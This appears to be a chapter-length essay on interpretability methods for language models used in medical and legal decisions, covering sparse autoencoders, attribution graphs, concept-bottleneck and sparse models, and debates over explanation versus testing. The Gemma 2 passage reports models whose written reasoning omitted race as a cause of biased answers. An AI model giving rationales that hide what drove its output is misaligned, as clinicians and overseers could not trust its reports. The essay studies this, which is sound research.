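Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, combined patching with three other methods to find which layers process medical knowledge. They measured how a model's activity grouped related symptoms, diseases and drugs, and how sensitive its output was to the parameters in each layer. They also removed one layer at a time and had another language model judge how much worse the answers became. The researchers, who work for the company Lumos AI, mapped five models in detail.

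Most of the evidence pointed to the first half of the layers in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but to the second half in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the Chinese model Qwen-32B. Researchers therefore can't rely on a map of one model to understand another.

Some of the details could matter to patients. One layer of the Llama model represented 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds quite differently, with no comparable jump at any other age. The researchers suggest that the model may treat young people as a separate group and could be biased towards or against them, but they didn't test whether this affected its medical advice. At some layers, descriptions of late-stage Parkinson's disease were closer to descriptions of a healthy person than descriptions of earlier stages were, but nobody knows whether this does any harm.

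Other findings are less certain. The Llama model seemed to group drugs by medical specialty more than by how they work, but its best scores were only 0.19 and 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups. The patching score for drug doses, which normally lies between 0 and 1, averaged 7.33 at the best layer in Qwen-32B, with a standard deviation of 12.29.

Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct map to compare theirs with, so they used four methods. Agreement between the methods makes a finding more credible. A map like theirs could help an engineer decide which layers to retrain, but it doesn't explain why the model recommended a particular drug to a particular patient.

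### Sparse autoencoders

With probes and patches, researchers have to choose a concept before they start. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without being told what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites a vector from the model as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

x is the original vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. D contains the dictionary of directions, and f says how much of each direction to use. Training sets W, D, b and c to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

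loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. Researchers keep the directions at a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making f smaller and D larger.

In the example with two neurons, the vector for pregnancy alone is (1, 0). The autoencoder could reproduce it with one unit of pregnancy. It could also use two units of pregnancy, one of contract law and one of baseball, because the extra units cancel out. Neither description has any reconstruction error, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the simpler first one.

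A higher λ gives shorter descriptions but more error. Researchers choose λ and the dictionary size, and different choices can give different features. For example, a larger dictionary may split "Texas" into several features. Lindsey and colleagues found multiple Texas features, including one that was active for texts about the state's law and government.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied existing sparse autoencoders to two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They used hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race, and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The most predictive feature was active for the words "African American", but also for mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. On its own, this feature predicted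 race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

To test whether the feature affected the models' answers, the researchers increased its activity and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the activity of a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models had to state the patient's race at the start of each answer, but none of the reasons they then gave mentioned race. This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit a cause of its answer, though the researchers had made that cause artificially strong.

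Removing the feature helped in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. The share fell to 64% when the prompt warned against stereotypes and to 46% when the researchers removed the feature.

Removing features related to race helped much less in realistic tasks, such as deciding from a patient's notes whether the person was at risk of cocaine abuse, or whether someone in pain should receive medication. Removing seven to nine of these features changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models may mix race with medical concepts in these tasks. If so, race could influence an answer even when a race feature is inactive.

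The labels can also mislead. One feature's public label was vehicle maintenance and repairs. In hospital notes, the feature was often active for heart valve replacements. Both involve replacing parts, but a doctor who saw that label in an explanation would be confused.

It is also unclear how often sparse autoencoders are better than simpler tools. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Ordinary probes did better and took little compute, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match them on several tasks, including detecting misleading patterns in data. This weakens one of the best arguments for sparse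 autoencoders, that they can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. But Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

### How attribution graphs work

A list of active features doesn't show how a model gets from a patient's symptoms to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace the steps in between.

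They first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing a vector. Its loss again combines squared error with a penalty for using many features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.

The researchers' largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same word as the original only about half the time when tested on words that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. When they study a particular prompt, they therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly. They can't interpret these terms, but the graph shows how much of the result depends on them.

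The graph then connects each feature to later ones. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight. If a pregnancy feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a later feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so software removes the least important ones. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

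Finally, researchers group related features by hand and test the result on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The original model evidently used a representation of the state, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

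### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on a medical case. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both can be signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure in pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for the condition were active inside the model.

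According to the graph, features for the patient's pregnancy, blood pressure and other findings activated the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributed most, then blood pressure, and the rest contributed much less. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

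The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. Features for the symptoms of preeclampsia became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. Its original answer therefore depended on the internal representation of preeclampsia.

The model's written rationale had also named preeclampsia, so the graph wouldn't have given a doctor a new diagnosis. The experiment added evidence that preeclampsia had affected the answer and was not just a justification the model produced afterwards. The graph also ranked the patient's findings by importance, which the rationale did not.

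This was a textbook case, and other graphs were harder to interpret. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph connected his breathlessness and swelling to heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the answer but were only weakly connected to his symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions.

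Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even then, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers warn that the preeclampsia result doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

Another of their cases may be relevant to invented legal citations. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks the model a question. Features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. His name had apparently suppressed the "can't answer" features, although the model had no correct answer to give. When the researchers weakened the features for familiar names enough, the model declined to answer.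 Something similar might happen when a lawyer asks for decisions by a famous judge, but the researchers did not test legal questions.

### What the graphs leave out

The original graphs don't explain attention. For example, they show that information moved from "pregnant" to a later word, but not why. Anthropic has since extended the method to explain some of this, but many questions remain open.

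A graph can also misrepresent how the original model reaches its output. The corrected replacement always produces the same output as the original, but Ameisen and colleagues note that it may do so by a different mechanism. The penalty for using many features can make this more likely, since a direct connection may need fewer features than the original model's chain of steps. Suppressing features in the original model is a useful check, but it tests only the steps the researchers choose.

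The work also takes time. When the method succeeds, a trained researcher usually understands a graph within one or two hours, and testing it takes longer. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour each, a 300-token recommendation would take more than seven working weeks, though a researcher would probably trace only the important tokens, such as the name of a drug. Someone also has to train the replacement model first, and probably retrain it whenever the original changes.

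Other groups have taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. But all these methods need access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

### Words that a model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a quicker way to read some of a model's activity. Their method, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is called the Jacobian lens. It turns the vector at a given layer into a ranked list of words, using this matrix:

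J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

h is the residual stream at that layer, and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h would affect h_final. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts to find effects that hold in many contexts. They then multiply h by J, rescale the result and convert it into token scores in the usual way. The words at the top of the list are those that h tends to make the model write, either immediately or later.

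In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list often contained words from neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done". When the model read a protein's raw sequence, the list indicated the protein's biological function.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this activity to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, which allows people to talk about it and reason with it. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activity in the model, it still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex internal reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

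The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

A hospital could use the lens to look for warning signs. If the word "faking" appeared on the list while a model read a patient's description of pain, someone should investigate. As with a chain of thought, the word's absence would be much less informative, because most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. The lists are also largely unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the basic method covers only single-token words, which excludes many medical terms. A patient's race could therefore affect an answer without any related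 word appearing on the list.

### One patient or one litigant

The preeclampsia experiment comes closest to explaining a decision about one patient. It supports only the claim that suppressing certain features changed the model's answer to this prompt. The patient was invented, however, and the experiment did not identify everything that contributed to the answer. If a real patient were harmed, investigators would need the same model, the exact prompt and access to the model's internal activity. They would also need some luck, because the method does not work in every case.

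None of these studies examined a decision about a real litigant. Suppose an asylum applicant's lawyer suspects that a model recommended refusal because of the applicant's country. If an expert suppressed the features for that country and the recommendation changed, that would be strong evidence for the applicant. If the expert found no such effect, that would be only modest evidence for the government, because the method could easily miss important parts of a computation, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

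Changing the country in the file and rerunning the model would usually be a better test because it is more direct, takes less work and doesn't require access to the model's parameters. Internal analysis could be more valuable when dozens of details imply the country and nobody can easily change them all. But in Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tasks, removing the race features had little effect even though the text stated the patient's race, so the method may not work any better when the country is only implied.

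These methods wouldn't be enough for a lender's refusal notice either, because they can't yet reliably identify all the main reasons for a single decision. They can sometimes show that a feature affected a particular output, which could help an expert challenge a decision but wouldn't be enough to justify one.

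## Can a transformer be built to be understandable?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs start with a finished model that nobody designed to be understood. Developers could instead constrain a model from the start so that people can follow its decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models of this kind, not on opaque models explained afterwards.

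### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly objects to training a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and presenting the imitation as an explanation. The simpler model can't match the original everywhere, or nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, and users may not know which ones.

An imitation can also give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS risk scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race may have improved the linear model's fit without playing any part in COMPAS itself. This objection doesn't apply to explanations made by rerunning the original model with changed inputs.

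Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed mistakes in the data that the team could then correct. She also reports that three rules based only on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks got 1% of those entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one mistake.

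The best-known medical example comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Doctors relying on a model that had learned this pattern might have sent such patients home. The researchers decided against the neural network because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

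In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the model also included some terms for pairs of facts. The asthma term visibly lowered the predicted risk, so an expert could correct it. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would probably not have revealed the problem, because those patients would have received the same intensive care. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque models the team tried.

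This approach is much less effective for text and images. A column headed "asthma" already has a meaning, but a single pixel doesn't, and the meaning of "fever" changes in "no fever" or "fever last winter". Something first has to turn the words or pixels into meaningful facts, and transformers are very good at that. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but this was before GPT-3.

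### Named concepts

Rudin's objection still applies when a built-in explanation comes from a second model that imitates the first. Mondal and Jagtap, for example, describe a vision transformer that developers train together with a small "interpreter", which learns to copy the main model's predictions and produces attention maps.

In a concept-bottleneck model, by contrast, the explanation is part of the calculation. The model scores the input on each of a list of named concepts, then uses a weighted sum of those scores to reach its answer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built classifiers of this kind from RoBERTa-base, a close relative of the smaller BERT. They used ChatGPT to suggest the concepts, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and another small model to estimate how well each concept fitted each text. They then trained one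 neuron per concept to match those estimates.

The classifier for reviews on the website Yelp has 248 concepts. It rated one review as negative because the customer complained about the price, although the lobster tails were great. When the researchers switched off "overpriced", the concepts "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" outweighed the rest and the rating became positive. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa. It classified 98.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for RoBERTa, and 94.5% of news articles, compared with 95.1%.

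Writing text is much harder, because no short list of concepts can determine every next word. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their text generator, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a set of unnamed neurons alongside the named ones. The version for news had only four named concepts: world, sport, business and technology. Turning one up produced text on that subject 85% of the time, but four concepts can't explain why the model wrote one sentence about football and not another. The text also seemed somewhat less natural, since on three of four datasets it was harder for a separate language model to predict than text from an ordinary Llama 3.

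### Word senses

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, constrained their models differently. Their Backpack gives every word in its vocabulary 16 "sense" vectors that never change with context. One sense of "science" favours words such as "fiction", and another favours "experiments". To predict the next word, the model adds up the senses of the words so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

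C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight in the prediction at position i. Multiplying the weighted sum of the senses by a matrix gives the score for every possible next word. If a sense of "penicillin" adds 4 points to the score for "rash" at full weight, it adds exactly 2 points in a sentence where its weight is 0.5.

People can therefore edit a word once and change its effect everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues found that job titles such as "nurse" and "CEO" tended to have one sense linked to gender. Shrinking that sense made the model predict "he" and "she" at much more similar rates, although the test was limited.

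The Backpack has 170 million parameters and predicts text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million, so the readable senses require 37% more parameters. It also scored 76.3% on a grammar test, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary model. The weights come from an ordinary transformer inside the Backpack, so a reader can see that "penicillin" contributed 2 points but not why its weight was 0.5.

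### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a transformer's whole computation readable. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to follow.

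The models learned to write Python code, in which quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One model chooses the closing mark with a circuit of 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which kind of mark opened it. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit.

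They could also predict a failure. Another circuit judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging over all the text so far, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and mislead the model. It did, and very long lists also misled ordinary transformers of similar ability. Few other methods for explaining transformers explain them this usefully.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3 and to use sparse models to study narrow parts of larger systems.

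Most of the remaining connections are also unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed nonzero parameters one at a time, had a language model describe the texts where this changed the transformer's predictions, and checked the descriptions on new text. In the strictest test, a short description worked for 15% and 9.6% of the parameters in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. A successful description identifies when a parameter matters but doesn't fully explain what it does.

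### Steerling

The company Guide Labs released a much larger model in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. The layer contains about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 that the model discovered during training, and a residual for everything else. The score for each possible token is an exact sum:

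score = contributions of all the concepts + residual

Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the total comes from concepts. That figure includes discovered concepts, so the share from concepts that people had named in advance could be much lower. The company has since given examples of discovered concepts that people can recognise, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026).

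Deleting a word to see whether it mattered is also a fairer test of Steerling than of most models, because Steerling learned to write by filling in blanked-out tokens, so a blank is a normal input.

Guide Labs compares Steerling with six other models in a summary of its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Steerling averages 51.6 on seven tests, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, the best of the six. Llama 2 used about twice as much computing power in training as Steerling, and OLMo 2 about four times as much, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. In smaller experiments that isolated this effect, the concept layer made predictions slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with model size. If that holds for much larger models, it would be strong evidence against the idea that capable models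 have to be opaque, though all these figures come from Steerling's developer.

In the technical report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) are careful not to claim that people can understand the whole model. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active. If Steerling recommended an antibiotic, a doctor might learn that a concept for kidney disease had contributed, but not why that concept was active.

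| Model | Size | What a person can read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-bottleneck classifier | Similar to the smaller BERT | Named concepts and their weights | Accuracy within about 1 point of an ordinary model |
| Concept-bottleneck text generator | 8 billion parameters | A few named concepts beside unnamed neurons | Less predictable text on three of four datasets |
| Backpack | 170 million parameters | What each word sense adds | 37% more parameters |
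| Weight-sparse transformer | Up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Complete circuits for simple tasks | 100–1,000 times the computing power |
| Steerling | 8 billion parameters | Concepts, many of them named | A small, fixed loss in prediction, according to its developer |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is 200 times the size of the largest models in this table.

### What a concept's name leaves out

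A concept can carry information that its name doesn't indicate, which researchers call concept leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. The contribution reported for "sports" would be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the answer.

This can happen because concept scores are usually numbers on a scale, and training rewards any variation in them that improves the final answer. Suppose a model gives "severe pain" a score of 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women with identical symptoms, and the concept has a weight of 3. Men then get 0.3 more points towards treatment. The explanation lists only severe pain, so it gives a doctor no reason to suspect that gender played a part. Similarly, a lender could truthfully report a low score for "stable employment" without knowing that the score partly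 reflected the applicant's postcode.

Sun and colleagues' review classifier probably has some leakage of this kind. To improve accuracy, they set a concept's training score to zero whenever it belonged to a different category from the text. "Overpriced" belonged to the negative category, so its score was zero for every positive review, including any that complained about prices. Training could therefore have taught the neuron to detect whether the customer was unhappy overall, as well as whether the price was too high. When the researchers switched it off, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, but another language model found a clear complaint about prices in only 79% of them. That model may have misjudged some of the rest.

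A concept can accurately detect what its name describes and still leak other information. Guide Labs reports that Steerling recognises its named concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, but a "sports" concept that recognises sport almost perfectly could also carry information about gender. To test for this, researchers would have to compare texts that are equally about sport and differ only in gender. With 33,000 concepts and many kinds of sensitive information, they could check only a small fraction of the combinations. Reducing each score to yes or no leaves less room for hidden information, but the threshold for "yes" could still be easier to reach in texts about men.

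A forum post about Steerling's release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the stronger objection that this kind of training could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. That seems less likely, because the concepts' contributions are part of the sum that produces the output. The concepts' names are a less reliable part of the explanation than their contributions.

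### Transformers that extract facts for a simple rule

Developers can also limit the transformer to extracting facts and use a simple rule for the final decision. Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients who score at least two points, with one point each for being over 65, being confused and breathing fast. A transformer finds these three facts in the doctor's notes, and ordinary software adds up the points. Anyone can check the sum, and a patient can learn exactly what would have changed the result.

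Text Bottleneck Models, which Sun and colleagues describe, work much like this. GPT-4 judges which concepts are present in a text, and a linear model uses those judgments to make the prediction. When Sun and colleagues built a similar system with a smaller language model, it classified 89.7% of news articles correctly, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary RoBERTa. They labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset because labelling was slow, which may explain part of the gap. Using this method on their largest set of concepts would have taken about 267 million queries. A hospital that needs a dozen facts about each patient would have a much easier task.

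Only the extraction remains opaque. The transformer might read "no longer confused" as "confused", or interpret "a bit muddled" as confusion more often in older patients. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) proposes measuring how reliable each of a language model's labels is and accounting for this when training the final model. Developers can also have the transformer quote the sentence it took each fact from, so a doctor can check it in seconds, though this won't reveal facts that the transformer missed.

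Shorter lists of facts are less likely to contain an error, which is also why Rudin distrusts a form with 130 entries. If the transformer gets 1% of facts wrong, independently, about 3% of patients will have at least one error in a list of three facts, and about 18% in a list of 20. But a short list also leaves out other details in the notes that might matter, such as that a patient lives alone and can't call for help.

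The design works best when the facts are easy to verify. In law, a transformer could extract the dates on which a tenant received a notice and replied to it, and a simple program could check whether the reply met a 14-day deadline. But if the rule requires a reply "within a reasonable time", deciding whether the time was reasonable is the legal judgement. A transformer that made that judgement would be deciding the case, however readable the rule was, so a judge should make it instead.

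## Is tested performance enough without an explanation?

Most transformers have neither concepts that people can read nor a simple rule that makes the final decision. A hospital that wants to use one must decide whether good test results are enough or whether its doctors also need to know why the model gave a particular answer.

### The case for relying on tests

Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and scientists are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors can justify prescribing such drugs with evidence that patients do better on them. If a trial shows that patients also do better when doctors use a model, the argument goes, the model's opacity shouldn't matter.

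Plausible explanations have also supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that this was false. If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate one, it will misdiagnose more patients, though Rudin doubts that hospitals often have to make this choice.

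People who trust testing can even cite the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Its predictions were right for patients who got the usual care, which included intensive care for those with asthma. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go home. On this view, hospitals should test a model on the exact decision they want to use it for. However, the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule that linked asthma to lower risk.

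Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust in opaque medical models with a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this can include:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model
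- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses has enough support of this kind, staff can trust a dose even if they can't follow the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace this evidence. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, users need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Like Rudin's objection to imitations, this one is weaker against methods that rerun the original model. Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They write that their theory does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable. They acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that their commentators worried mainly about the theory's merits.

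Other critics think current explanations offer doctors false hope. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) describe Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not its output for one patient. Doctors often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better.

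### Do people meet a higher standard?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) compare models with people in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and worry that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning like this:

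1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. The concern is therefore a mistake.

Some psychological evidence supports those who consider tested performance enough. Emma Young (2022) describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms than from people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Part of the public demand for explanations may therefore rest on this mistaken belief.

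But Hill rejects the argument, and its second step is doubtful. If two decision-makers are equally opaque, it may be right to ask for more from both, or from whichever one can more easily provide it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

Scale is one reason to treat models differently from doctors. A radiologist's bad habit affects her own patients, and a colleague with different habits may notice it. A shortcut in a popular model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it. But researchers can run a model on thousands of old cases in a day, which they can't do with a radiologist. It is therefore reasonable to test a model much more than a person, but these differences don't show that the model must also explain each output.

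### The case for requiring reasons

Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, for example, because people need to understand how such complex equipment can fail. They add that medicine's acceptance of some unexplained drugs does not make ignorance desirable. They also think medicine does not have to choose between explanations and trials. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors usually see. Developers could use explanations to reject implausible models before paying for a trial.

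Models also vary in ways that drugs don't. Every tablet of a drug contains the same substance, whereas a model's output can depend on the brand of scanner or the wording of a note, and its developer may later update it. The difference is only partial, though, because doctors also give drugs to patients older or sicker than those in the trials, and have to guess how well the results apply.

The most practical reason to want an explanation is that doctors have to know when to overrule a model. Suppose a model with 95% accuracy warns that a patient who looks well has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can't tell from that figure whether this warning is wrong. If she learns that the warning depends on a heart rate of 180, and sees that the sensor has come loose, she can dismiss it. Cinà and colleagues think this kind of check works better for health records, whose entries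 have clear meanings, than for images.

People who trust testing can rightly answer that the doctor should examine the patient and look at the sensor anyway. But she has many patients and many readings to check. An explanation would help her choose where to start, but if it were misleading, she would start with the wrong reading.

Durán and Jongsma think a model's reliability justifies believing its predictions but not automatically acting on them. In their example, a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at higher risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and want to put safety first. Knowing how the algorithm reached its prediction might not settle the matter, because the doctors disagree about which risk to take.

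For the same reason, Durán and Jongsma don't think opacity itself threatens patients' autonomy. A system that recommends only the treatment that gives the longest life may fail a patient who cares more about avoiding pain, whether or not the system is transparent. They suggest that systems rank suitable treatments and list their risks, for the doctor and patient to discuss. They also note that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they can't fully explain how the scanners work. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

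In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation on the grounds that people need to be able to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. Someone who knows how a benefits office decides can prepare a better application and challenge a refusal based on a mistake. Lowering the error rate would not enable applicants to do either. Some philosophers add that officials owe people proper consideration of their circumstances, and an official who merely passes on a model's answer may not have given it.

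The argument that tested performance is enough is stronger for some decisions than for others. A patient with a suspected tumour mainly wants the right diagnosis, and a biopsy can confirm it however the model reached it. A refused asylum seeker may have no comparable way to show that the decision was wrong, so the reasons matter much more. Even in an asylum case, an official who has weighed the evidence independently can give good reasons without understanding the model.

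### How much a perfect test record proves

Suppose a model makes no serious errors in n test cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, statisticians often set the chance to 5%. For small values of p, the solution is approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

When a model completes a test without an error, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is the rate that would have given it a 5% chance of doing so. After 300 cases without an error, the bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, and a single error among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

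A test can miss a rare error. If a model makes a fatal mistake in one of every 10,000 cases on average, it has about a 37% chance of making none in a test of 10,000 cases.

Testing on this scale is possible for an X-ray classifier if a hospital has a large archive of confirmed diagnoses. It is much harder for a language model that writes treatment advice, because someone has to judge each answer. At five minutes each, judging 30,000 answers would take one doctor 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work.

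The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error would do and how well the alternative performs. If doctors make a certain mistake in one case out of 100, a model that avoids it in all 300 test cases is probably no worse at that task. A hospital would want far stronger evidence before it let a model set doses of a potentially fatal drug without review.

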